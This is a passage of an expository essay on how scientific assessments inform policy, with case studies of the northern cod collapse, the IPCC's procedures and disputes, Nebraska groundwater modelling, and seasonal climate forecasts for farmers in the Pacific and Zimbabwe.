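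Her remedy is a richer set of institutions that can bring in the relevant groups while keeping expertise separate from politics. She found this hard to achieve in practice, and governments with few specialists would find it harder still. A later study, *European air pollution assessments*, examined how the EU's own clean-air programme used the convention's science. It concluded that the science could remain credible, legitimate and relevant there only under certain conditions, including a broad scientific base in every country so that each could follow the analyses the EU commissioned.

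Stacy VanDeveer's *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (1998) explains why Eastern governments nevertheless paid growing attention to this kind of work. It compares the "big players" in European air policy with peripheral states, many of them formerly communist. The peripheral states contributed less research on the effects of pollution and used assessments less to form or defend a negotiating position. They also had weaker domestic institutions for connecting assessments to policy, and air pollution mattered less to them than larger political and economic problems.

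VanDeveer suggests that these states may have learned more about politics than about chemistry from the assessments. When the most influential participants agreed on what to assess and which goals the work should serve, officials elsewhere took it as a sign of where European policy was heading. Poland applied for EU membership in 1994 and Bulgaria in 1995, and applicants had to adopt the Union's environmental laws. An official in Sofia could now learn from a technical discussion of critical loads what rules Bulgaria would soon have to meet.

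The prospect of membership, rather than anything the modellers did, had made their work more relevant. This kind of salience requires little belief in the science, because an official may read an assessment closely to find out what Germany wants while doubting every figure in it. VanDeveer's explanation fits well with Andonova's. Prospective membership explains why both governments began to listen, but since both countries were applicants, it cannot easily explain why they responded differently. The way the assessments involved local groups seems to explain that difference better.

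### The northern cod

European fleets had fished for cod off Newfoundland since about 1500. *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a history of the fishery by the advocacy group Probe International, says they took 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes a year for centuries. Foreign trawlers took far more in the 1960s. In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast, which put most of the northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, under one government. Many people expected the new authority and better computer models to end overfishing.

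The plan was for scientists to estimate how many cod there were and calculate how many the fleet could catch without reducing the stock's ability to replace itself. The Department of Fisheries and Oceans would then set a quota. The scientific advice came from the Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee, which was part of the department and so, in Alcock's terms, about as embedded as an assessment body can be.

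Nobody can count cod directly, so the committee estimated their numbers from research vessel surveys and from the catch rates of offshore trawlers, meaning how much fish they caught for a given amount of fishing. If a trawler catches half as much in an hour as it used to, there may be half as many fish. But a steady catch rate does not reliably mean that the stock is steady, because cod gather in dense shoals and trawler crews with sonar are good at finding them. If the stock falls by half and the survivors crowd into half the area, an hour's fishing can bring in as much as before.

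An overestimate of this kind soon leads to overfishing. Suppose scientists estimate a stock at 1 million tonnes and the department sets a quota of 200,000, intending to take a fifth. If there are only 500,000 tonnes, the fleet takes two-fifths. The stock shrinks but catch rates stay high, so the next quota takes an even larger share.

In the 1980s, many inshore crews, who fished from small boats near the coast, reported falling catches. Cash and colleagues describe how the assessments included offshore catch rates but had no comparable way to include inshore observations, even though these contradicted the claim that the stock was healthy. Scientists often regarded fishermen's reports as anecdotal and self-serving. Inshore crews did have an interest in the outcome, because they competed with the trawlers for the same fish, but so did the trawler companies, whose figures the committee used.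 Inshore catches also depended on how many cod came close to shore in a given summer, so a bad season did not prove that the whole stock had declined.

In 1989 the scientists concluded that they had been overestimating the stock for years. They advised a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's quota of 266,000. The minister set the quota at 235,000. By 1992 so few cod were left that the government closed the fishery on 2 July, putting some 30,000 people out of work. The government had intended the moratorium to last two years, but the stock did not recover. Thirteen years after the closure, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2005) was still considering, in a discussion document, the consequences of legally protecting the cod as an endangered population. The government reopened a small commercial fishery only in 2024.

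### Bad science and lost trust

The scientific error and the loss of legitimacy were separate failures. The error need not have come from a committee giving its employer the answer it wanted, because an independent university team that used offshore catch rates in the same way could have overestimated the stock by just as much. A department could also consult fairly and still misread the data. Inshore fishermen objected to the process because it counted the offshore fleet's observations and not theirs, and that objection would have stood even if the stock estimate had been right.

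Both failures arose partly because the committee had no good way to use the falling inshore catches, which were a warning that the offshore figures might be misleading. A fairer process could also have improved the science in this case, but somebody would still have had to decide how far to trust many local reports of uneven quality.

The 1989 quota decision was a third kind of failure. By then the committee had recognised its error and told the department, but the minister still allowed nearly twice the recommended catch, which better science alone could not have prevented. In a thesis on the collapse, Judith Chisholm examines how policymakers manipulated weak science to serve other objectives, and asks whether better science would have prevented the overfishing. In *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Hutchings (2022) recalls "tenuous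 hypotheses" about the stock's collapse and recovery, which raised questions about political influence on the scientific advice. His is only one participant's account, but it gives some support to the suspicion that the problem went beyond an honest mistake.

The inshore fishermen had reached that conclusion in the late 1980s. They thought the department favoured other interests and that its scientific committee was subject to the same politics. Cash and colleagues report this from published research, including a 1994 book by Alan Christopher Finlayson. His 1991 sociology thesis, *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis*, examined the assessments made between 1977 and 1990.

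After the collapse, the department replaced the old system with a Regional Assessment Process that was more transparent and included a wider range of people. It also began paying inshore fishermen to carry out regular surveys, which put their observations in a form scientists could use. Early interviews by the Harvard team suggested that the reforms had improved the legitimacy and credibility of the assessments. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the interviews were preliminary and took place when there was much less cod to fight over.

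### Conflict and representation

According to the Harvard researchers, whether close ties help or hurt depends on how contested the issue is and how widely the host institution represents the people affected. If there is little conflict, or the host represents all sides, an assessment can be deeply embedded in it without losing much legitimacy. If the conflict is sharp and the host seems to belong to one side, the other side will distrust whatever the host's scientists find.

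In New England, the scientists worked for a federal agency, while a regional council with many members from the fishing industry drew up the rules. The scientists' assessments were ominous, but according to Alcock the decision makers ignored them. He concludes that the assessments were embedded too little in New England and too deeply in Newfoundland.

| Setting | Ties to the decision maker | Conflict | Whom the host represented | Result |
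|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAINS in the sulphur talks | Moderate | Sharp in 1985, less so by 1994 | Governments of East and West | Shaped the 1994 protocol |
| RAINS in Poland and Bulgaria | Weak | Costs fell unevenly on domestic groups | Governments, but few domestic groups | Little influence |
| Northern cod | Very close | Sharp, between inshore and offshore fleets | Everyone in law, the offshore fleet in inshore eyes | Trusted inside the department, distrusted outside |
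| New England fisheries | Weak | Sharp, over limits on catches | The federal government more than the industry | Ignored |

Representation explains the air pollution case better than conflict does. Sulphur was contested when Britain and Poland refused the first protocol, yet both later negotiated on the basis of RAINS. IIASA and the convention had members on every side, as this explanation requires. But the Cold War had also ended and cuts had become cheaper for Britain, so the conflict was milder by 1994. Because broad representation and milder conflict both favoured the use of RAINS, this case is not enough to determine which mattered more.

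In Newfoundland the explanation depends on what "represents" means. The department was legally responsible for the whole fishery, so on paper it represented the inshore crews as well as the trawler companies. If the crews were unrepresented only in the sense that they felt so, the explanation comes close to saying that the assessment lacked legitimacy because people found it illegitimate. A more useful test would rely on facts an observer could have checked beforehand, such as who sat on the committee and whose data it used. Newfoundland clearly fails that test because the inshore crews' observations had no regular place in the calculation. RAINS passes because each government could supply and correct its own data.

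The two fisheries differed in more than how close their scientists stood to the decision maker. Newfoundland's assessments were optimistic for most of the 1980s, while New England's were ominous, and any organisation finds it easier to act on good news, whoever delivers it. When the Newfoundland scientists brought bad news in 1989, the minister overruled much of their advice even though they worked inside the department. Moving New England's scientists closer to the council might have won them a hearing, but it might also have exposed them to pressure to soften their warnings. Clark and colleagues rightly list the effect of the host institution among their "more speculative" conclusions, which rest on only one or two cases each.

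The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on North Atlantic fisheries, tries to manage both dangers. Founded in 1902, it had nineteen member governments when Cash and colleagues described it. It had made its decision-making more democratic and held meetings where fisheries managers and scientists reviewed the research programme and the form of the advice. This can keep scientists close to their users without placing them under one ministry, but the members are governments, and an inshore crew may feel no better represented there than in Ottawa. The Harvard team was still studying how the council's users regarded it. The team had also found little evidence that overfishing had declined much in most national waters since the 200-mile limits came in, so even a well-placed adviser may struggle to get governments to restrict a fishing industry.

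## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: participation, approval and error

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attempts the same balance as the fisheries council, on a much larger scale. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It reviews published research every five to seven years but does no research of its own. Treaty negotiators, ministries and courts use the results. People who want an international assessment of another problem, recently including AI, often propose copying it.

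### How the panel makes a report

The IPCC has three working groups. The first covers the physical science of climate change, the second its effects and how to adapt to them, and the third ways of cutting emissions. An elected bureau of climate experts from every region oversees the work. The bureau serves for a whole assessment cycle, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21 March* (2022).

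A cycle starts with scoping, in which experts draft an outline of each report and governments agree on it in plenary session. The secretariat then invites governments and observer organisations to nominate authors, who work unpaid, and the bureau makes the final choice. For the fifth assessment it chose 831 people from 3,598 nominations, and for the sixth 721 from 2,858. The rules call for a range of scientific views, a mix of new and experienced authors, and at least one author from a developing country in each chapter team, normally two or more.

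Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments then review the second, together with a draft of the summary for policymakers. Authors must answer every comment in writing, and review editors check that they do. The first working group's 2021 report received more than 78,000 comments.

At the final session, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors in the room. The 2022 session on cutting emissions took two weeks. A sentence passes only if no government objects and the authors agree that it still matches the chapters. Delegates can therefore delete or qualify a finding, but they can't insert one that the chapters don't support. They accept the full chapters without editing them.

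The panel does not use the Harvard project's terms for any of this. Applied to its procedure, they give roughly the following.

| Step | What it is meant to secure | What it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree the outline | Salience, because users choose the questions | Credibility, if they appear to keep awkward questions out |
| Governments nominate authors and the bureau selects them | Credibility through expertise, legitimacy through regional balance | Legitimacy, if a government holds back its critics |
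| Experts and governments review drafts | Credibility | Salience, because review takes years; legitimacy, if only rich countries have staff to comment |
| Governments approve the summary | Legitimacy, and salience to the governments that approve it | Credibility, if politicians appear to edit the science |

### Whose scientists and whose emissions

The panel's founders gave priority to credibility. Cash and colleagues note that the founders concentrated on peer review and vetting participants, and that developing countries soon began questioning how few of their scientists and concerns the process included. In *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) found that only 10 percent of the first assessment's authors worked at institutions in the global south. In December 1990, the year of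 that assessment, the UN General Assembly put the climate treaty talks under its own authority, as many developing countries had wanted, instead of leaving them with the panel or its parent bodies.

The political scientist Frank Biermann's Harvard study *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* found that the panel and similar bodies had some influence on policy in India, but not much. Biermann explains that global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent capacity to research them, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments. The low ranking was a problem of salience, which more Indian authors alone would not have fixed. The limited research capacity made it hard for Indian officials to have people they trusted check foreign findings. The study supports the view that participation mattered, but one country with all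 three problems cannot show how much.

The dispute over methane shows what Indian experts and officials objected to. Cattle and flooded rice fields emit methane, a greenhouse gas, and India has many of both. An inventory that adds this methane to carbon dioxide from cars and power stations makes India look like a major culprit. Indian critics replied that emissions from a poor farmer's rice and a rich commuter's petrol were not morally comparable, and that countries should be compared by their emissions per person and their past emissions. In 1990, for example, the United States emitted about nine times as much carbon dioxide as India in total, but about thirty times as much per person. Raghunandan recounts how India resisted American attempts to shift the blame from fossil fuels to Asian cattle and paddy fields.

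Part of the quarrel was about facts, such as how much methane rice fields emit. Kandlikar and Sagar, in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, describe a climate research field dominated by industrialised countries, and discuss the campaign in which Indian scientists measured this methane themselves. Their figure was roughly a tenth of an earlier American estimate extrapolated from measurements made elsewhere. Wider participation improved the science in this case, as well as the fairness of the process. The quarrel was also about whether to count emissions per country or per person, which measurement could not settle.

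In a companion paper, *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations*, Biermann found that many parts of global assessments favoured neither north nor south. But some left out relevant information, or framed the problem or used methods in ways that suited one side. Even a few such cases can give officials a reason to distrust the rest.

In 1989 the panel set up a special committee on developing countries' participation. It also used a trust fund to pay for their experts' travel and gave each working group co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. By the sixth assessment the global south's share of authors had reached 38 percent. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that the share is 42 percent for the seventh, or 280 of more than 660 people.

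Low-income and lower-middle-income countries together supplied only 14 percent of authors in the sixth cycle. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that 42 percent of authors on several recent reports came from Europe, and less than a third from Africa, Asia and Latin America combined. The share of southern authors also depends on whether they are counted by citizenship or workplace. Half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of southern countries, but some of them work in the north. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions, one of them at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. *Adverse Climate*, written by contributors to the sixth assessment, describes barriers that limited what southern authors, non-native English speakers and others could do even after they were selected.

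One contributor told interviewers that half a dozen white European men could write a good climate report, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. If so, broad authorship gives the panel influence that expertise alone would not. It has not ended the dispute with India. *Indian climate experts slam latest IPCC report* (2014) records complaints that the fifth assessment portrayed poor countries as the main emitters, though one of its authors defended the attention to recent emissions as "pragmatic". After the sixth, scientists in Chennai and Bengaluru objected to its net-zero scenarios. According to ThePrint's *Why Indian scientists are critiquing IPCC report*, these scenarios allow rich nations more energy and leave less for developing ones. The acid rain model had a similar problem, since the cheapest plan overall could be a bad deal for one country. Indian authors can point out the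 problem, but they can't remove it while the research literature consists mostly of models built elsewhere.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The panel's worst crisis of credibility came from a paragraph that few people had noticed. The second working group's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The chapter cited a report by the campaigning organisation WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article reporting a remark by an Indian glaciologist. The chapter's figures for shrinking ice also match those in a 1996 study of glaciers worldwide, but that study projected the shrinkage by 2350.

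In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper arguing that it was too early to blame global warming for the glaciers' retreat. Rajendra Pachauri, the panel's Indian chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The ministry's paper had weaknesses, but the 2035 date was wrong, and in January 2010 the panel expressed regret and admitted that it had not applied its standards of evidence properly. Journalists looked for more mistakes and found that the same report put 55 percent of the Netherlands below sea level, when the true figure is 26 percent. A Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong figure, so government involvement did not guarantee accuracy.

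The timing of the panel's admission made matters worse. Weeks earlier, somebody had released more than a thousand emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, several of whom had written for the panel. Critics accused the scientists of manipulating data. British inquiries later cleared them of dishonesty but criticised their lack of openness.

Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, judged the assessment process successful overall but found that the glacier authors had not properly considered some of the reviewers' comments. The failure therefore came after the reviewers had commented, when nobody made the authors respond adequately. The committee also found that the second working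 group had expressed high confidence in some statements for which there was little evidence.

The committee asked for stronger review editors, clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals, consistent language about uncertainty, a policy on conflicts of interest, and an executive committee that could act between plenary sessions. By the end of 2011 the panel had adopted much of this, along with a procedure for correcting errors. The committee had also asked that the executive committee include some outsiders, but the panel filled it with its own officers.

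Some of the best evidence on public trust comes from Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and colleagues, who compared surveys of Americans from 2008 and early 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent. Trust in climate scientists also fell, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views, although Americans still trusted scientists more than other sources. The study concerned the emails more than the glacier error. A recession and dwindling news coverage may also explain part of the decline.

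Governments reacted differently from the public, and from one another. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said in February 2010 that his country could not rely on the panel alone, and promoted a domestic network of climate researchers that would also help with the lack of capacity Biermann had described. But India remained a member, and in 2015 the parties to the climate treaty invited the panel to write a special report on warming of 1.5°C, which they would probably not have done if they thought its work unsound. No error in the fifth or sixth assessment caused a comparable scandal. The reforms may have worked, though serious errors were rare before them too.

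### Who owns the summary

The glacier claim was not in the summary for policymakers, so the governments had never debated it line by line. The approval session is meant less to check accuracy than to make the governments co-owners of the findings, so that none of them can dispute the science at treaty talks.

Critics reply that governments reach this agreement by removing whatever embarrasses them. Their best evidence comes from the third working group's session in Berlin in April 2014, where delegates deleted graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they also cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report especially summary* describes rich countries deleting language that implied large payments to poor ones, and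 calls the result "fairly anodyne".

Governments also add material to reports. During the 2018 session on the 1.5°C report, Third World Network reported that Saudi Arabia asked for a general statement on gaps in knowledge, with support from Tanzania, Egypt, Pakistan, India and China. An oil exporter has an obvious reason to emphasise uncertainty, but one of the gaps was the lack of regional assessments of impacts, which a Tanzanian minister might well need. Depending on who makes it, the same request can be an attempt to weaken a report or a fair complaint about its salience.

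The deleted material usually stays in the chapters, as the income graphs did. This limits the damage to credibility, since anyone can compare the summary with the chapters, but few ministers will read them. In Berlin, governments cut material on responsibility and money, where each had most at stake. A negotiator who wanted to know which forms of international cooperation work would have found the approved summary less useful than the draft.

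The evidence that approval creates ownership is mixed. In December 2018, two months after the panel approved the 1.5°C summary by consensus, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. In 2021, however, all the parties accepted the Glasgow Climate Pact, which repeats the summary's finding that emissions must fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 to hold warming to 1.5°C. The International Court of Justice also treated the panel's reports as the best available science in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, and noted that the states before it agreed on this. Over several years, governments' approval seems to make a finding hard to dispute in public, but it cannot make them act on it.

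Approval also lets a dissatisfied government put its objections on record. According to Third World Network, India told the 2022 session that the report's scenarios led to "highly inequitable" outcomes. India still joined the consensus on the summary.

### The seventh assessment

Because the panel needs every government's consent, any government can block a decision. In the seventh cycle, which began in 2023, this has delayed agreement on when to publish the reports. Many governments want the three working group reports ready for the second global stocktake in 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will review their collective progress. Others want to spread the reports over 2028 and 2029. By October 2026 the panel had failed to agree on a timetable at six sessions in a row.

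At the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026) gives the dates in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

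The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the report on physical science would be out by then. Under options 1 and 4, ministers would still receive the other two reports before that year's UN climate summit, if it is in November as usual.

Those who want more time say that authors, chosen only in August 2025, would have less than three years to work, and that a compressed schedule would overload reviewers and small ministries. Their argument appeals to credibility and legitimacy, while the case for an earlier report rests on salience, since it would arrive when governments need it. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as favouring 2029 for the second and third reports. The New Indian Express' *UN climate panel fails to agree date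 for global warming update* also names China among those seeking a delay.

The least developed countries have the fewest officials to spare for reviewing drafts, but as a group they oppose the delay. The group's chair joined ministers from more than 30 countries in a letter criticising governments whose "entrenched interests" conflict with cutting emissions. Their opposition weakens the claim that poor countries need a slower timetable, although the shortage of reviewers is real. Zambia proposed dealing with the shortage by keeping the review periods from overlapping and giving developing countries more support. The Addis Ababa session ran past its scheduled end, when delegates from smaller countries needed to go home.

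The United States government has stopped taking part. Mohite (2025) reports in *Between urgency and inclusion* that it pulled out of a February 2025 session in Hangzhou days before the session began. The Trump administration also told federal climate scientists to stop working on the panel's assessments. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the panel and IPBES, the biodiversity platform.

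Tandon counted 55 authors at US institutions when the panel published its list in 2025, second only to Britain's 59. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, had only one, down from eight in the previous cycle, and the listing gave a retirement date for that author. With 55 US authors, the panel can keep most of the American expertise that supports its credibility. But if no US delegation attends the approval sessions, the US government will have no say in the wording and an easy reason to reject it, although approving the earlier summaries did not stop it from leaving.

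The panel resumed its suspended session online in December 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments approved enough money for work to continue through 2027 but again postponed a decision on the timeline. As a result, authors are writing the reports without knowing when they are due.

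## Aquifer models in Nebraska and El Niño forecasts: boundary work in practice

The climate panel lets governments agree on the outline of a report and approve its summary, but does not let them rewrite the chapters. This is boundary work, which means managing the boundary between science and decision making. Some of the Harvard researchers' best evidence on boundary work comes from much smaller projects, including a groundwater model in southwest Nebraska and rainfall forecasts for Pacific islands.

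### Why both sides want a boundary

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the idea of boundary work in 1983 to describe how scientists set their work apart from what they regard as non-science. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed science's practical use when comparing it with religion and its purity when comparing it with engineering. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied the scientists advising American regulators, applied the idea to policy, where who answers a question can depend on whether it is classed as science or policy. For example, experts will set the safe dose of a chemical if that counts as science, and officials will if it counts as policy. David Guston then described boundary organizations, which work between experts and officials and answer to both. He studied the office that handled patents and licences for discoveries at the US National Institutes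 of Health.

Cash and colleagues point out that scientists need the boundary between science and politics to protect their credibility, and politicians need it to protect their claim to represent the public. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) describes what happens at either extreme. If nothing crosses the boundary, researchers learn nothing from practice and contribute little to it. If the boundary disappears, politics can distort the science, and politicians start to look like mouthpieces for technical experts.

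The same problem arises between disciplines, between levels of government, and between scientific and local knowledge. Jargon, for example, speeds up conversation within a group but obstructs it between groups. Clark and Tomich's team studied a research programme on farming at the edges of tropical forests, in which natural scientists at first tried to do the social science themselves. Their mediocre results threatened the credibility of the whole programme.

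Groups can work together across a boundary without agreeing on why the work matters. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed this in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, where professional scientists depended on amateur collectors. They called the specimens, maps and other things both groups used boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise. A forecast can also be a boundary object. A water manager on Guam uses it to decide quickly how to allocate water, while a climatologist uses it to learn how the ocean and atmosphere behave.

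### Modelling the High Plains Aquifer

Much of the US Great Plains lies over the High Plains Aquifer, underground water that farmers use to irrigate wheat, corn and cotton and to support large herds of livestock. By 2000, there had been growing signs for 25 years that farmers were pumping out too much. In southwest Nebraska, a water management district covering several counties worked with scientists on a model of its part of the aquifer.

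The core of such a model is a simple balance. If flow to and from neighbouring areas is ignored, the yearly fall in the water table is

F = (P − R) / S

P is the water pumped out in a year and R the water that seeps in, both expressed as a depth spread over the whole district. S is the share of the aquifer's volume that releases water when it drains. Real models divide the aquifer into many small blocks and also calculate the flow between them. In southwest Nebraska, users wanted to know what would happen if the district capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat, which needs less water. With invented figures and S set to 0.15, the answers might look like this:

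| Option | Pumping (cm a year) | Recharge (cm a year) | Fall in water table (cm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 2 | 80 |
| Cap on pumping | 11 | 2 | 60 |
| Switch from corn to wheat | 8 | 2 | 40 |

No single group could have produced such a table. An advisory group of farmers, the district and state water managers chose the questions and the regulatory options. Scientists from the US Geological Survey brought modelling skill, knew how the local water connected to the rest of the aquifer, and had colleagues who could review the work. Researchers at the University of Nebraska added the economics and agronomy and put data from across the state into a common form. The district's technicians measured the water level in local wells.

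The district's manager and the county extension agent, whose job is to bring university research to farmers, kept this collaboration working. They took questions to the scientists, brought explanations back to the farmers, and negotiated who would do what, while leaving the scientists in charge of the science.

The manager and the extension agent both had reason to listen to each side. A locally elected board hired the manager and could fire him, but state agencies and the courts could enforce state rules against him. Another local board hired the extension agent, who also answered to an academic department at the state university. Contracts set out what each participant would deliver. Other groups could join later, which mattered when water quality or large hog farms became an issue. The arrangement had been developing since the 1970s, so the district had decades to build the trust it relied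 on.

By the late 1990s, managers in several Texas districts had concluded that they needed to limit pumping, but they had few ties to university researchers, federal scientists or state officials. They could not show local people that limits were worthwhile, or say which kind would work best. As the decade ended, they began to build the kind of relationships that Nebraska already had.

The contrast supports the case for mediators, but the two states' laws also differed. Texas treats groundwater largely as the landowner's property, so a manager there would have had a harder time winning support for limits even with a good model. Cash and colleagues also judge success by whether a district had a model its users trusted. That is an important step towards conserving water, but farmers can trust a model and keep pumping.

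### El Niño in the Pacific and southern Africa

Every few years, unusually warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific and changes rainfall over much of the world. This warming, called El Niño, is part of a cycle known as the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO). Because the ocean changes slowly, climatologists can often estimate months ahead whether a region is likely to have a wet or dry season.

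The Pacific ENSO Applications Center opened in 1994 to turn such estimates into information islanders could use. Its partners were the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the universities of Hawaii and Guam, and agencies for water, farming and emergencies. It served Hawaii, Guam, Samoa and the Federated States of Micronesia. Its staff met regularly with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry to explain El Niño and find out what they needed to know.

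The center's forecasts could cover the flow of a particular stream or the rain on just one side of an island. Local agencies supplied rainfall and streamflow records, which improved the forecasts and gave managers reason to believe them, so salience and credibility rose together. The center also had to satisfy both NOAA, which controlled its funding contracts, and the local agencies, which could stop working with it.

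In southern Africa, Cash and colleagues found no organisation that linked forecasters, monitoring stations and users in this way. The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, based at Columbia University in New York, tried to fill part of the gap with NOAA funding. It lacked standing in the region because it was foreign, and other researchers advised it to work through local institutions. Many farmers received forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them, or lacked the means to act on them. A mediator could help with the first two problems, but farmers who can't afford different seed also need money.

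### Testing workshops in Zimbabwe

The Pacific and southern Africa differ in wealth, size and how easily users can reach a forecaster, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a mediator. Anthony Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata came closer to isolating it in Zimbabwe, where they ran workshops themselves and tracked what farmers did.

Seasonal forecasts began with a poor record among farmers. An account of NOAA's meetings with farmers, published in a Tudor Rose collection, reports that many had heard of the official forecast and were eager to use it in planning, but few did because it reached them too late. Patt's *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers* adds that one apparent mistake could reduce trust for years, as happened in Zimbabwe after the 1997–98 season and in Brazil a few years earlier.

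A forecast can seem wrong when it isn't. If forecasters give a 70 percent chance of a dry season, the season should turn out not to be dry three times in ten. But a farmer who heard only the word "drought" on the radio will reasonably conclude that the forecasters were wrong.

The odds also affect which seed to plant. In an invented example, long-season maize yields 20 bags in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, while short-season maize yields 12 and 8. If the chance of a wet year is p, the average yields are 4 + 16p and 8 + 4p, so long-season maize yields more on average when p is above one-third. A forecast that raises p from 25 to 50 percent therefore makes long-season maize the better crop on average. A family without savings might still plant short-season maize, or some of each, because a harvest of 4 bags could mean hunger. They need to know both the odds and how each crop copes with a dry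 year.

The researchers first tested whether farmers with little schooling could use probabilities, because officials might doubt it. According to the Tudor Rose collection, almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities played gambling games. The results suggested that farmers could work with uncertain forecasts if somebody discussed the uncertainty with them in detail.

The main study, *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005), compared farmers who learned about the forecast at a workshop with others who heard it in the usual ways. Raloff, who covered the study for an American science magazine, reports that the team invited a random cross-section of farmers in several villages to short workshops before planting. The organisers explained the government's rainfall forecast, why it was uncertain, and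 which planting strategies might suit it.

The harvest data came from two villages over two seasons, 2002–03 and 2003–04. The first was dry and the second wet, and the forecasts were fairly accurate both times. Farmers who attended a workshop were several times more likely than others to change when or what they planted in response to the forecast, according to Science News' *Sow what?*. Farmers who used the forecast also had better harvests, relative to their own past yields, than those who did not. The gain was especially useful in the second year, when farmers in these normally dry villages could risk planting long-season maize.

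The evidence that workshops lead farmers to use forecasts is fairly strong, because the researchers chose whom to invite at random. Some bias could remain if more enterprising farmers were more likely to attend. The evidence that using a forecast improves harvests is weaker, because farmers decided for themselves whether to use it. Comparing each farmer's harvest with their own past yields accounts for lasting differences in soil and skill, but those who changed their plans may also have had more labour or better seed that season. The two forecasts were accurate, so we also know little about how long farmers would keep trusting forecasts after a bad one.

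The workshops did not resolve farmers' difficulties with forecasts across Zimbabwe. Grey (2019), in *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households*, surveyed 217 households in the country's Chirumhanzu district. Most had access to seasonal forecasts, and almost half of the respondents got them by radio. Some still found the forecasts inaccurate or hard to understand, and some relied on traditional signs instead. Broadcasting a forecast costs far less than discussing it in every village, but farmers can't ask a broadcaster what the forecast means for their fields.

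### Six functions and a shorter list

Cash and colleagues use Nebraska, the Pacific and their other cases to identify six functions that an intermediary can perform. Their 2003 article, which drew on more than 30 case studies, reduces the list to communication, translation and mediation. It reports that systems with a serious commitment to managing boundaries linked knowledge to action more effectively than those without one. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

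| Function | Example | Place in the shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Participation from both sides | Farmers and state managers put questions to the modellers | Communication |
| Coordination of expertise | The extension agent brings federal models and local well data together | Communication |
| Translation | Pacific staff explain forecasts to managers, and managers' needs to modellers | Translation |
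| Mediation | The Nebraska manager negotiates roles but leaves peer review to scientists | Mediation |
| Accountability to both sides | Local boards and state bodies can each discipline the mediator | Supports mediation |
| Boundary objects | Everyone works on the same model or forecast | Supports all three |

Two-way communication mainly serves salience, because scientists learn what users need. Translation affects credibility by helping users judge why a finding deserves belief. Mediation contributes most to legitimacy when each side can see that the other has not taken over. Fearnley and Beaven (2018) interpret the three functions in much the same way in *Volcano alert level systems* and apply them to US volcano observatories.

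A history of volcano warnings gives a good example of translation. In December 1989 a Boeing 747 flew into ash from the Redoubt volcano in Alaska and lost power in all four engines. The pilots restarted them about a kilometre above the nearby peaks. The scientist in charge of the local observatory proposed a four-colour warning code for airlines. At the next staff meeting, specialists in earthquakes, mudflows and ash expanded it into a six-by-six grid to cover everyone's concerns. After the meeting they went back to four colours, and the international civil aviation body adopted the code in 2005. The grid would have given more scientific detail, but a pilot or dispatcher needs to know quickly whether to avoid the area.

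Much of this work depends on individuals who have standing on both sides. Cash and colleagues mention a hydrologist who became a water manager, an extension agent who had farmed, and a farmer who became a crop scientist. They call this finding preliminary, but it suggests that copying Nebraska's organisational structure would not be enough.

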